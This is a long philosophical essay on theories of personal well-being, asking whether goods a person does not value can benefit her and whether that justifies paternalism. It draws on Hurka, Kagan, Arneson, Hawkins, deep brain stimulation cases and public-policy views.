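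In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) calls a hybrid theory *radical* if neither half has any value without the other, and *moderate* if each half has some value alone but the two together have more. Some theories treat the halves differently. Shelly Kagan, for instance, has explored the idea that well-being consists in enjoying objective goods. On this view, goods that a person doesn't enjoy add nothing to her well-being, and enjoying other things adds a little at best.

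Kagan requires that a person enjoy the good itself. If a man reads poetry while eating chocolate and enjoys only the chocolate, he has a pleasure and a good but doesn't enjoy the good. Kagan also requires the right connection between the good and the enjoyment, which plausibly means that the good causes the enjoyment. In life B, Mara feels happy while she studies, but her happiness comes entirely from the treatment, so on Kagan's view her happiness and her studies don't combine.

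On Kagan's view, then, Mara is right that knowledge she doesn't enjoy would do nothing for her well-being, but wrong to think that she is doing well now. A life in which she enjoyed learning would help her most, so her relative has a good reason to look for a better teacher if one could give her that. If nothing could, he has no reason to make her study, and she will have to find her well-being in friendship or some other good she does enjoy.

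Kagan allows that knowledge can make a *life* better even when it adds nothing to the person's well-being. Like Hurka's account of perfection, this lets him say that Mara's life lacks something without saying that she would benefit from having it.

Hurka argues that hybrid theories mostly don't let people decide part of their own good. The attitude in the combination has to be *fitting*, or appropriate to its object, so pleasure in counting blades of grass adds nothing. Whether an attitude is fitting doesn't depend on what the person thinks or wants. So in his view the half that looks subjective is really another objective good, the good of responding correctly to what is valuable.

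Bruno-Niño defends a separate benefit of this kind with the example of Cocoa, who has worked hard at drawing and now produces beautiful landscapes. In one version, she is proud of them. In another, she is ashamed because nothing she does is good enough for her. In a third, she feels no emotion, but each finished drawing gives her the taste of chocolate ice cream, which she loves. Bruno-Niño thinks that Cocoa gets an extra benefit only when she is proud, because if we cared about her, we would surely want her to have the pride and not just the taste of ice cream.

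Mara's pleasure is rather like that taste, in that it feels good but isn't a response to anything in her life. Bruno-Niño can accept that it benefits her and still say she lacks a further benefit. But that further benefit doesn't depend on whether she wants to have the fitting attitude. A person alienated from objective goods may be just as alienated from the pride she is supposed to feel about them.

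### What an unwelcome good is worth

The constraint is false if a good can benefit someone even slightly without engaging her. But a slight benefit might not be worth the pleasure Mara would have to give up for it. Let *d* be the fraction of its full value that a good keeps when the person doesn't care about it. If the three goods are weighted equally, this discount changes the totals just as a lower weight did in the first comparison of the two lives. Life A is worth 9 + 2*d* and life B is worth 6 + 10*d*, so life B is better only if *d* is greater than 0.375.

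Some hybrid theorists also discount pleasure that isn't taken in anything worthwhile. If such pleasure keeps a fraction *e* of its value, the totals are 9*e* + 2*d* and 6*e* + 10*d*. The table gives examples, with invented values where a theory doesn't specify them.

| Theory | *e* | *d* | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Arneson's view, with equal weights | 1 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
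| Radical hybrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kagan's view, if other pleasures count a little | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unwelcome goods keep half their value | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Unwelcome goods keep a fifth of their value | 1 | 0.2 | 9.4 | 8 |

In the last row, the constraint is false, but Mara is still right to prefer the treatment. So showing that unwelcome goods have some value does not show that Mara would be better off with more of them. The radical hybrid has the opposite problem, because it puts both lives at zero even though Mara is very happy in one and fairly happy in the other. Hurka mentions a milder version of this objection, that some extra pleasure from eating chocolate surely makes a person's life at least a little better.

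The threshold also depends on how much knowledge and achievement are worth to someone who does care about them. If a point of either is worth only half a point of pleasure, *d* has to be more than 0.75. If it is worth only a quarter of a point, life A is better even with no discount.

Adding up points also favours Mara because it assumes that the ninth point of pleasure is worth as much as the first. Hurka describes a *balancing* theory, on which a good matters more the less of it a person has compared with other goods. One simple way to model this is to add the square roots of the scores. The totals are then 3 + 2*d* for life A and about 2.45 + 4.47*d* for life B, so life B is better once *d* is above roughly 0.22. Mara already has so much pleasure that losing some of it matters relatively little.

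Hurka thinks *d* is substantial. He asks us to imagine that Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money and takes no interest in the game itself. Woods has plenty of pleasure in his life. He even likes being out on the course on a sunny day, but a job counting the grass there would give him the same pleasure. Hurka thinks this life is significantly better than one in which Woods earned the same money by counting grass, and he says the same of a Picasso who paints only for money.

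Like Mara in life B, this Woods has pleasure and real achievements but doesn't care about the achievements as such. If Hurka is right about Woods, *d* may well be above 0.375. But it is hard to tell whether we are reacting to how well Woods's life is going or to how well he is playing. Hurka's doubts about "good for" make this harder, because on his view there is no separate question about what benefits Woods. Woods also plays for a reason of his own. If somebody had made him play when he would rather have been counting blades of grass, fewer people would be confident that the golf was good for him.

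Steven Wall and David Sobel defend a hybrid theory that gives attitudes a more independent role. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025), they tie subjectivism to what they call warrantless attitudes, likings that nothing about the object calls for. If a person prefers one whisky to another, the one she prefers is better for her, even though her preference isn't a correct response to a better drink. Their *Hybrid Goods* (2025) applies the idea to goods like friendship, which combine this kind of value with value from objective features. If research and music are equally worthwhile, or nobody can rank them, a person's warrantless liking for one can make it the better choice for her.

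They call their theory a *robust* hybrid because either source of value can benefit someone without the other. Mara's pleasure counts even though nothing warrants it, and some of the goods she feels nothing for may count too. But *d* can differ between goods. A friendship does a person no good if she doesn't enjoy the friend's company at all, whereas practising the violin may develop her talent and her ear even if she dislikes it. If knowledge and achievement keep different fractions of their value, life B is better only when the two fractions add up to more than 0.75.

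Wall and Sobel also question why anyone who believes in objective goods would accept the alienation objection. Such a person already thinks that something Mara values less can be better for her than something she values more, which should seem alienating too. If he can tolerate that, they see no reason for him to insist that a good she doesn't value at all can't benefit her.

This is a good argument against hybrid theorists who treat the constraint as non-negotiable, but they can answer it. Railton required only that a good be attractive to a person "in some degree". Someone who likes painting a little and gardening a lot may be surprised to hear that painting is better for her, but she can see something to like in it. Mara can't see anything to like in knowledge, and being told its exact value wouldn't help her.

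The robust hybrid still applies a form of the requirement to lives as a whole. A life isn't good for someone who suffers throughout it, even if they achieve great things, and great pleasure doesn't make a pointless or degraded life good. Mara's life on the treatment isn't degraded, and other things in it, such as her friendships, might be enough to keep it from being pointless.

### Goods that most people come to value

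Reichlin doesn't discount unwelcome goods. He argues that very few of them stay unwelcome. Following Henry Sidgwick, he says that the goods on the list are *desirable*, which is different from being desired, and he gives five conditions that something must meet to be desirable:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome and enjoy it, even if they hadn't wanted it.
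3. The satisfaction it gives lasts.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People who lose it miss it deeply, even if they hadn't particularly enjoyed it.

Health is a clear example of the last condition, since people who have it hardly notice it until they fall ill. Reichlin thinks that friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health all meet the conditions. He says that people's desires are evidence that these things are good but don't make them good. He gives the example of a person who has never wanted friends, lets someone persuade him to try friendship, and finds that his life is better for it.

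This gives him a reply to the alienation objection. Someone indifferent to one of these goods will very likely come to favour it once she has experienced it, so it isn't lastingly foreign to her. He treats Arneson's example of Samantha similarly, saying that she couldn't deeply love the other person without somehow endorsing her relationship.

Reichlin's prediction is plausible for most people, and it gives a relative a fair reason to encourage Mara to try a course or two. It doesn't help with someone who tries and stays indifferent. Reichlin admits that such people may exist, and says their failure to accept a good doesn't detract from its goodness. But the objection was about what is good for *them*. Milk is good for most children, but not for a child who can't digest it. Reichlin also allows that autonomy may be less valuable for people who find decisions distressing. Since he lets a good's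 value vary with a person's psychology, he needs to explain why it can never fall to zero.

He can soften the problem by pointing out that nobody needs everything on the list. *"Objective Menu" Theories of Wellbeing* (2015), a blog post, likewise recommends thinking of objective goods as a menu. The same things need not be good for everyone, and a life isn't seriously lacking just because it leaves something out. Mara could then skip knowledge and choose friendship or music. But the post says that a life spent passively attached to a pleasure machine is not especially good. The menu would therefore protect someone with unusual tastes, but not someone who wanted only pleasure.

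Engineered pleasure is a problem for Reichlin's test. He suspects that pleasure doesn't belong on the list because it generally fails to give lasting satisfaction, but Mara's pleasure does last. She welcomes it, knows that she has it, and would presumably miss it if it stopped. Only the first condition is in doubt, since most people have never had the chance to want such a treatment. If the treatment became common and popular, engineered pleasure might meet all five conditions.

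Knowledge might stop meeting them, because people on the treatment wouldn't miss what they had forgotten and fewer would want to learn. Reichlin could answer that the satisfaction must come from something that suits human beings as social and rational animals, and he does say that desirability rests on basic features of human nature. But then what belongs on the list depends on human nature, and like perfectionists, he has to explain why a good that suits human beings in general must be good for Mara.

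## From what is good for someone to what may be done to her: medicine and public policy

Suppose the perfectionists are right, and knowledge would be good for Mara, the contented woman on the mood treatment, even though she doesn't care about it. Her relative wants to take her off the treatment and enrol her in a course. His argument is:

1. Life B, with less pleasure and more study, would be better for Mara than life A.
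2. So we may press life B on her.

The conclusion needs a further premise, such as that anyone may impose on a competent adult whatever would be better for her. Few people believe this. Even if a woman would be happier without her husband, her friends may not force the couple apart. Fletcher thinks it is a mistake to call objective-list theories autonomy-violating, since no theory of well-being implies how we should treat people who don't want what it counts as good. In *Enhancement for well-being is still ethically challenging*, Nagel (2014) similarly argues that altering people's brains needs moral scrutiny even when the aim is to make them better off.

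A more modest premise, that a large enough benefit can justify a small enough interference, is plausible. But to use it, the relative would have to show how much Mara would gain, how bad the interference would be, whether it would work, and why he is the right person to carry it out.

Hedonists and subjectivists can use the modest premise too. Suppose Vera leads life B and refuses the treatment because she thinks bliss would make her shallow. A hedonist scores life A at 9 and life B at 6, so he has as much reason to press the treatment on Vera as a perfectionist has to take it away from Mara. A subjectivist who counts informed desires could overrule Mara by citing what her fully informed self, Mara-Plus, would want for her. Even a subjectivist who counts only actual desires might hide a man's biscuits because the man wants to be healthy more than he wants to eat them. Giving up objective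 goods would therefore change who has a reason to interfere with whom, but it wouldn't protect everyone from interference.

### What insisting can mean

Someone who insists that knowledge is good for Mara may only be expressing an opinion, or he may be about to force her to attend classes. Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* helps distinguish these cases because it defines paternalism broadly, to include omissions as well as acts, and interfering with someone's decisions as well as limiting her liberty.

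| What the relative or an official does | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|
| Judges that Mara's life is poorer than it could be | No |
| Tells her so | No, if he is honest and leaves the decision to her |
| Makes the treatment lapse each month unless she renews it | Disputed |
| Refuses to supply the treatment | Only if he refuses for her sake |
| Makes her study | Yes, if he does it for her sake |

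Mara may find the relative's judgement insulting, but it doesn't interfere with anything she does. Telling her the truth about what she is missing doesn't either, and may help her decide. Lying, however, interferes with how a person decides. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson imagines someone exaggerating the dangers of smoking to stop a woman named Sally from taking it up. Sally can still smoke, but the liar has replaced her weighing of the risks with his own.

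Defaults are harder to classify. Mara can renew her treatment whenever she likes, so she keeps all her options. But if an official made the treatment lapse monthly in the hope that she would forget to renew it, he is using her inattention to get a result she doesn't want. On Ben-Moshe's broad definition, that probably counts as interfering with her decision. The clinic must have some default, though, and a default that matches what most patients want isn't paternalistic just because someone had to choose it.

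A tax may be more coercive than a default. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg opposed criminal bans that protect competent adults from their own voluntary choices, but he allowed the government to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. He thought criminal penalties were a different kind of coercion. Arneson points out that a tax can also force people to give something up, and a high enough tax on Mara's treatment would do that.

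Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. A doctor acts paternalistically if he refuses Mara the treatment because he thinks she would be better off studying, but not if he refuses because other patients need his time. Even a paternalistic refusal may not be wrong, since Mara may have no right to his services. Compulsory study is much harder to defend, because people normally have a right not to be confined to classrooms.

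### A patient who asked to be a little happier

In the Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the science writer Lone Frank describes a real refusal involving a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and an anxiety disorder. Stimulation through electrodes implanted in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had worked rather well against his symptoms. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him at each one to rate his well-being, anxiety and inner tension from 1 to 10.

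| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an almost uncontrollable ecstasy. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which also made the $5,000 battery last longer.

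The next day the patient felt fine, but before going home he asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, that moods need room to rise and fall, and that good events should still feel good. The patient gave in and agreed to come back for check-ups, but he soon stopped coming. Frank wonders whether the patient found another doctor who was willing to raise the voltage.

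Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in "How Happy Is Too Happy?" (2012). They thought doctors had no duty to exceed established therapeutic settings at a patient's request, and pointed out that heart patients don't calibrate their own pacemakers. They didn't think using stimulation to make people happier was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown that people benefit from it, while the system costs about $20,000 and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000.

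The cost is a good reason not to operate on healthy people, but this patient already had the electrodes and only wanted a different setting. The lack of evidence is a better reason to refuse him. He had tried 4 volts only briefly, and one volt more had brought back most of his anxiety, so nobody knew what several weeks at a higher setting would do to him. Even a hedonist might have refused. But the same uncertainty could have justified a short trial with an early check-up, and he might have kept his appointments if he had been offered one.

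Synofzik's remark about good events expressed a view of what a good emotional life is like, not a concern about missing evidence, and the patient apparently didn't share that view. To that extent the refusal was paternalistic, though only mildly, since the patient could go to another doctor. The comparison with pacemakers doesn't help much either because, as Frank says, few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

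The patient's request also deserves more weight than Mara's contentment in one respect. He made it at 3 volts, in an ordinary mood, after experiencing both higher and lower settings, so we can't dismiss it as a product of the euphoria he was asking for.

Frank also recounts a case from 1986 that helps explain why doctors are wary. Surgeons implanted an electrode in a middle-aged American woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and gave her a device with which she could stimulate herself. She found the sensation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. She developed an irregular heartbeat and a sore on her finger, lost interest in her husband and children, and often neglected to wash. Her family eventually pressured her to seek help, and few people would blame them. But anyone who cared only about her health and future comfort would have had reason to step in, so the case doesn't show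 that we may press objective goods on someone who is indifferent to them. Mara's treatment, by contrast, is safe and leaves her able to look after herself.

### Switching off a happy patient

Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a young woman whom the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys was treating with stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. At one setting her compulsions were no better, but she suddenly felt very happy and asked him to leave the device as it was. He switched it off, explaining that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy.

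Denys's refusal sounds harsher than Synofzik's, but it was arguably less paternalistic, because he appealed to the limits of his job rather than to his patient's good. Schermer doubts that those limits are strict enough to settle the matter. Doctors already prescribe beta blockers for stage fright and perform cosmetic surgery. One broad definition counts a person as healthy if she can achieve her vital goals, which may include happiness.

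Schermer then asks whether the setting improved the woman's well-being. She uses L. W. Sumner's theory, on which a person does well if she finds her life satisfying and judges that it is going well, provided she knows the relevant facts and her values are her own. Schermer thinks a patient who knew that her compulsions were as bad as ever, and that electricity was causing her good mood, would probably not judge that her life had improved. But this patient asked Denys not to change the settings, so she evidently knew what was causing her mood, and she said that she finally felt well. Schermer allows that artificial happiness may sometimes be better than realistic misery, and suggests that a doctor who insisted on the misery would be paternalistic.

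The stimulation might have produced the request. Schermer holds that a new outlook is a person's own if she understands how she came to have it and approves of it afterwards, though some other writers require her to approve beforehand. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose that doctors use the reversibility of brain stimulation to get more authentic treatment preferences. Denys could have asked the woman again with the device off. If she had still wanted the happy setting, it would have been much harder to say that only the current made her want it.

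Schermer nevertheless concludes that stopping the treatment was probably justified. Respect for autonomy protects patients from treatment they don't want, but it doesn't entitle them to any treatment they ask for. Medical skill is also scarce, and relieving severe illness matters more than making people happier. These are good reasons for a surgeon to refuse to implant the device in a healthy person, but they are weaker once a patient has it and values what it does, because switching it off takes away a benefit she already has.

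*Unexpected Benefits that Challenge the Orthodoxy of DBS Outcomes* (2016), a commentary on another patient, Ms. L., is more favourable to such requests. Stimulation had affected her in ways nobody intended, and the commentary argues that a lucky result can still be a proper benefit. If Ms. L. can go on shaping a self she wants, the stimulator is no less appropriate than many other things people use for that purpose.

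Researchers who develop these devices are more cautious. *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* reports interviews with 23 people working on stimulators that measure brain activity and respond to it. Seventy per cent expected enhancement to become technically feasible, but all of them thought it should wait. They worried about safety and fairness, and some considered enhancement unnecessary or unnatural. Mara's treatment is safe by stipulation, and fairness mainly concerns other people. The remaining objection, that enhancement is unnatural or unnecessary, gives a doctor little reason to think that stopping Mara's treatment would benefit her.

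### Promoting what people see as good for them

A doctor can ask a patient what she wants from her life, but a government has to make policy for millions of people who disagree about well-being. In "Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?" (2015), Daniel Haybron, who devised the case of the diplomat Angela, and Valerie Tiberius assume that governments may sometimes try to improve citizens' well-being, and ask which conception of it they should use. Their answer is *pragmatic subjectivism*, the view that a policy should promote what its intended beneficiaries see as good for them. This would mean promoting pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians.

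Pragmatic subjectivism is a view about policy and leaves open what well-being is. Haybron and Tiberius argue from respect for persons, so their conclusion could hold even if perfectionism were true. An official might know that learning would benefit Mara and still be wrong to promote it for her sake. Their view is therefore easier to defend than the endorsement constraint, according to which goods a person rejects don't benefit her at all. Arneson's poet Samantha, who seems to benefit from a poem she thinks worthless, is a counterexample to the constraint but not to pragmatic subjectivism.

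Pragmatic subjectivists judge what someone sees as good for her by her *personal welfare values*, the things she values and sees as bearing on her own well-being, rather than by all her preferences. A man may buy cigarettes every morning while believing that his health matters far more to how his life goes. Going by his values, we would help him to quit, even though his purchases make cheap cigarettes look like a benefit to him. Arneson wouldn't call this help paternalistic, even if it restricted the man's liberty, because we would be acting on his own present view of what is good for him.

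For Mara, pragmatic subjectivism recommends leaving the treatment alone. The government could still pay for evening classes for her neighbours if they value learning. In Tübingen, Synofzik would have needed to find out whether his patient thought a higher mood would make his life better or was only giving in to a craving. Anyone who tries to benefit many strangers, including the designer of an AI system, has to decide whether to defer to people's values in this way.

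The main difficulty is that people's values may result from deprivation. A girl whose family has taught her that education is not for girls may sincerely see no value in it for herself. A pragmatic subjectivist can answer that justice requires the government to educate her, whatever she thinks about her own well-being. This is a good answer where someone has wronged the person or denied her something she was owed, but it gives no reason to interfere with Mara.

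Pragmatic subjectivism also leaves open how much coercion a government may use. The smoker values his health, but he might still resent a ban on cigarettes as an insult to his ability to run his own life. Haybron and Tiberius tell a government what to aim at when it tries to benefit him, but the government still needs a separate justification for any coercion it uses.

### Opportunities that nobody has to take

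The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which would let a government promote objective goods without making anyone accept them. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen contrasts a person who fasts with one who starves. Neither is well nourished, but the one who fasts could eat. Nussbaum lists central capabilities and thinks governments should generally secure these for adults and let them decide which to use.

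On this approach, the government would make sure that Mara could afford a course and stop her treatment if she wanted to take one. It would do this even though she sees no value in learning. A pragmatic subjectivist would have no reason to do it for the sake of her well-being. The opportunity might matter to her if she changed her mind. If she never did, she would have little reason to feel alienated by a course she was free to ignore.

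Rutger Claassen's "Capability Paternalism" (2014) questions how far a government can limit itself to providing opportunities. Capability theorists usually say that a government will have to promote functionings themselves only in exceptional cases. Claassen sorts the exceptions that Nussbaum allows into five categories. He argues that a capability theory can hardly avoid these exceptions, and that some of them tend to expand.

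A child who never learns to read won't have the opportunity to read as an adult, so the government requires her to go to school. Adults can also lose abilities they don't use. Suppose that after twenty years on the treatment Mara found it almost impossible to concentrate on anything difficult. She would still be free to enrol in a course, but she would have lost much of her capability to learn. To preserve it, a capability theorist might want to require her to take a month off the treatment every year. Mara would then have to do something she doesn't want to do in order to protect an opportunity she doesn't want.

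Claassen thinks that how paternalistic a capability theory is depends on how much it leaves to individual responsibility, how many capabilities it lists and how it specifies them. If the list includes only the ability to take up learning, occasional access to a teacher may be enough for Mara, but if it includes the ability to reflect critically on her life, she may have to practise doing so.

### Arneson's case for overruling people

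Arneson thinks we may sometimes overrule a competent adult about her own good, even if her choice is fully voluntary. Feinberg objected to protecting such a person by a criminal ban on the ground that her life belongs to her. Arneson replies that no right is so strong that it should prevail whatever the consequences. Just as property rights protect a spare shirt button as well as a house, a right against paternalism would rule out seat-belt laws as well as a theocracy that dictated how everyone must live. He thinks it would be "fanaticism" to refuse to interfere when the interference is slight and the person's good at stake is enormous.

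Arneson tests this with a law that makes hikers wear bright red during hunting season. Feinberg could defend the law by pointing to hikers who don't know the danger, to hospital bills and to the distress of a hunter who shoots somebody. Arneson therefore stipulates that all the hikers know the danger and have insurance, and that the hunters wouldn't feel guilty. Some of the hikers like taking risks. Arneson still thinks the law is obviously sensible, because it keeps hikers from being shot.

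Arneson also thinks Feinberg gives too much weight to whether a choice is voluntary. Someone can deliberate carefully and still ruin her life, or have an excellent one through luck and impulse. People differ in how well they choose, often through no fault of their own. A strict rule against paternalism seems more attractive than it should if we forget those who choose badly.

Arneson thinks the case for paternalism is stronger if some things are objectively good for people. If a person's good were only the satisfaction of her desires, letting her right to decide take precedence over her good might not matter so much. But if she can miss out on something really worthwhile, he thinks "a hard coercive shove away from the bad" may do her a great deal of good. He also counts autonomy as a key part of a good life, so he doesn't think people would do well if others ran their lives for them.

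This makes Mara's case hard for a paternalist. If *d* is the fraction of its value that a good keeps for someone who doesn't care about it, and the three goods have equal weight, then moving her from life A to life B would gain her (6 + 10*d*) − (9 + 2*d*), or 8*d* − 3 points. She would gain 5 points if unwelcome goods kept all their value, but only 1 if they kept half. Forcing the change on her would also reduce her autonomy. If that loss were worth 2 points, the change would benefit her only if *d* were greater than 0.625. So the alienation objection can weaken the case for paternalism even if it is only partly right, because any discount on unwelcome goods makes the gain smaller.

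Arneson's examples also involve harms that nearly everyone recognises. The hikers may enjoy danger, but they presumably don't want to be shot, and most methamphetamine users don't want the long-term misery that comes with the drug. Mara faces nothing she would regard as a disaster. Making her study for years would also restrict her far more than a rule about what to wear in the woods. One can accept Arneson's conclusion about the hikers and still think nobody should take Mara off her treatment.

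### Overruling someone by her own standards

Ben-Moshe distinguishes two ways of overruling someone's judgement about their own life. In one example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood products on religious grounds, and a physician gives them to him anyway because society regards such beliefs as mistaken. In another, a riding accident leaves Mr. R. paralysed and dependent on a ventilator. A few days later he asks his doctors to disconnect it, although two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted his judgement and wants to refuse his request.

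The physician relies on a standard *external* to his patient's values, while the intern relies on an *internal* one. An internal standard can come from a person's true self, meaning the values most deeply her own, or from her ideal self, a version of her with more imagination or more coherent values. Ben-Moshe still counts the intern's plan as paternalistic, because it goes against what Mr. R. now judges best, but he thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify.

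A patient might resent having his ideal self's values forced on him as much as he would resent having a stranger's forced on him. Ben-Moshe replies that it matters whether the patient could come to accept the authority of those values by deliberating. A blow on the head might also make him accept them, but it wouldn't show the same respect for his ability to reason.

Mara's relative can appeal to an internal standard, as the intern does, if Mara loved learning before the treatment or if Mara-Plus would want her to study. If he appeals only to human nature, his standard is external. In either case, he can try to persuade her if she could come to agree with him by thinking it over. Mr. R. may be too shaken to think clearly, and he will die if the doctors do as he asks. Mara, by contrast, is calm, her treatment is reversible, and she can reconsider later. Her relative therefore has little excuse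 for using force if she is open to persuasion. If she isn't, he would be imposing a standard that she could never come to accept by reasoning.

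## When must a good engage the person? The dispute of 2017 to 2023

Mara might see no appeal in learning while she is on the treatment and come to love it once she stops. Knowledge would then engage her when she has it but not when she makes the choice. Railton never specified which of these times matters. Between 2017 and 2023 several philosophers took up the question, and some doubted that anyone had given a good reason to accept his requirement.

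### Dorsey's argument from valuing

Dale Dorsey (2017), in *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, calls the requirement the subjectivist's "trump card". Subjectivists have to accept awkward conclusions, such as that counting blades of grass is good for Rawls's mathematician, who wants to do nothing else. Dorsey sees little reason to accept them except to keep a person's good connected to the person, and he argues that there is little reason to believe in this connection. He doesn't think its intuitive appeal is enough, because many intuitions conflict with it. Many people think, for instance, that Arneson's Samantha gains something from a poem she considers worthless. Hawkins replies that Dorsey overstates the conflict, since people who find the requirement compelling are rarely persuaded by the counterexamples. That may be true, but it gives someone who is undecided no reason to take either side.

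Dorsey's own defence, which he calls the "relationship to value" argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. Something can be good without being good for a particular person. To be good for her, it must also stand in a special relation to her, which Dorsey calls a kinship relation.
2. People are valuers, and valuers have a peculiar relationship to the things they value.
3. For a valuer, valuing something is both necessary and sufficient for kinship with it.
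4. So nothing is good for a valuer unless she values it.

Dorsey adds that kinship comes in degrees, so that the more a person values something, the more closely it is related to her.

This improves on Railton's appeal to what is intolerable, because it suggests why the requirement should hold for a person's good but not for morality. Hume's knave can owe his neighbours honesty even if he has no kinship with it. A perfectionist will object to step 3, much as he would to Rosati's argument from autonomy, because Mara is a reasoner as well as a valuer, so Dorsey has to show that valuing is the only relation that counts. Dorsey holds that people should be "sovereign" over their own good. This claim would explain why valuing comes first, but a perfectionist doesn't accept it either.

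Dorsey's requirement is also stricter than Rosati's. Rosati required only that a person could come to care about something, and that capacity can last a lifetime. Dorsey requires that the person actually value it. Because people often start and stop valuing things, anyone who requires actual valuing has to say when it must occur.

### Hawkins on the goods a person already has

Hawkins thinks a good must engage the person at the time they have it. Her example is Samia, who writes for a newspaper only to make a living. Writing gives Samia no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it. Various people claim that being a writer is still good in itself for her now, as she is, but Hawkins can't believe this.

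Some of this reaction may be to Samia's misery. Mara's studies in life B (less treatment, more study) don't drain her. But Hawkins's reasoning doesn't depend on Samia being miserable. She looks in turn for pleasure, happiness and a belief that writing matters, and finds none of them. She would also find none of them in a Samia who was cheerful but indifferent to her job.

Hawkins draws from this case what she calls the *simple constraint*, on which something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if she has some positive response to it at that time. The response can be a sensation, a feeling or a favourable judgement, as long as it is at least partly conscious. The constraint is only a necessary condition, so a positive response doesn't by itself make anything good for her.

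It needs two repairs. If a woman has a friend for twenty years, the friendship seems good for her the whole time, even when she is doing her accounts and not thinking about him. Hawkins therefore also accepts an "on-going positive engagement", a lasting attitude, such as valuing, that shows itself in conscious responses fairly regularly. She doesn't say how often they must occur, but requiring them constantly would be too strict, and one in twenty years would be too few.

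The other difficulty is that people may benefit from things they don't know about. Many desire theorists think that if a woman wants her daughter to be safe, and she is, the mother benefits even if no news ever reaches her. Hawkins doesn't want to rule this out, so her final version has two parts:

- If the person is aware of the thing, she must have a positive response to it or an ongoing positive engagement with it.
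- If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively if she had been aware of it.

We imagine the person becoming aware of this one thing and otherwise staying as she is, whereas Railton's adviser has full information and perfect reasoning. If Mara had made a discovery without realising it, we would ask how she would react to the news while on the treatment. She wouldn't care, so the discovery isn't good in itself for her.

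Hawkins argues that even if a person can benefit without noticing, her psychology at the time still matters. Otherwise, she could benefit from something she would think deeply bad if she found out about it. Whatever explains why a good should suit the outlook of someone who knows about it should apply equally to someone who doesn't.

### Goods a person might have later

Hawkins tests the constraint with the case of Maria, who has the talent to be an excellent writer and would thrive as one if she could get through the first excruciating years. Hawkins holds that carrying on is good for Maria, but only because it leads to goods she will respond to later. Hawkins holds that the struggle has no value in itself for her in the meantime.

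A harder case is a man so depressed that he can't respond positively to anything, whose loving family are trying to get him into treatment. Hawkins can say that he has a reason to accept treatment, even if he doesn't see it, and that his family have a reason to help him, because treatment could lead to a life with many goods in it. But she denies that their love is good in itself for him while he can't respond to it. Some readers will resist this, especially if they imagine that he never recovers. Hawkins can still say that the family's love is admirable, and that they were right to keep trying because he might have come to respond to it. She also thinks this result helps explain why depression is so bad, since it cuts people off from things that would otherwise benefit them.

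So Hawkins needs an account of good choices as well as of goods. At any moment, the rest of a person's life could go in several ways, and the best is the one with the greatest balance of good over bad for her. A good choice moves her towards one of the better lives. She may have to change a great deal about herself to get there. Hawkins thinks that in such cases nothing guarantees that the prospect will attract her beforehand.

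Hawkins gives the example of Miserable Maud, who believes that pleasure comes from the devil and avoids it with some success. If hedonism is true, Maud would do best to adopt a gentler religion, but a full description of the pleasures awaiting her wouldn't tempt her at all. The artist Martha may be equally unmoved by the medicated life that would be best for her. Since such people will exist whichever theory is correct, Hawkins concludes that a theory of well-being needn't guarantee any link between a person's present motives and her future good. She rejects even the indirect link in Rosati's two-tier internalism.

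Hawkins's constraint also challenges Railton's positive account, because someone might get exactly what her fully informed self wanted her to have and never see anything good in it. Railton's best reply is that this informed adviser knows how the actual person would respond and imagines being about to take her place, so the adviser would be unlikely to choose something that would leave her indifferent for life. This still allows exceptions, but a subjectivist can exclude them, without giving up much, by adding Hawkins's condition to the account. The account would then rely on the person's own response, rather than the adviser's wishes, to prevent alienation.

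### Van der Deijl's dilemma

Willem van der Deijl used the difference between having a good and choosing it against the subjectivists themselves. He distinguishes two readings of the requirement:

- **Broad:** something contributes to a person's well-being only if it attracts her both when she benefits from it and when she is deliberating about it.
- **Narrow:** something contributes to her well-being only if it attracts her when she benefits from it.

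He takes attraction to be partly felt, so merely judging a thing valuable doesn't count. He argues that desire theories fail the broad reading and that the narrow reading gives them no advantage over hedonism.

In the case he calls *Homework*, Ben is good at school but doesn't enjoy it. He loves computer games and has no wish to study, go to college or have a professional job as an adult. His parents correctly predict that he will want these things later. If he studies, his life as a whole will contain more satisfied desires than if he plays games now, so a desire theorist has to say that studying is better for him. The desire theory therefore fails the broad reading, because neither studying nor the future it leads to attracts Ben at present. It passes the narrow reading, because he will want his college education and his job by the time he benefits from them.

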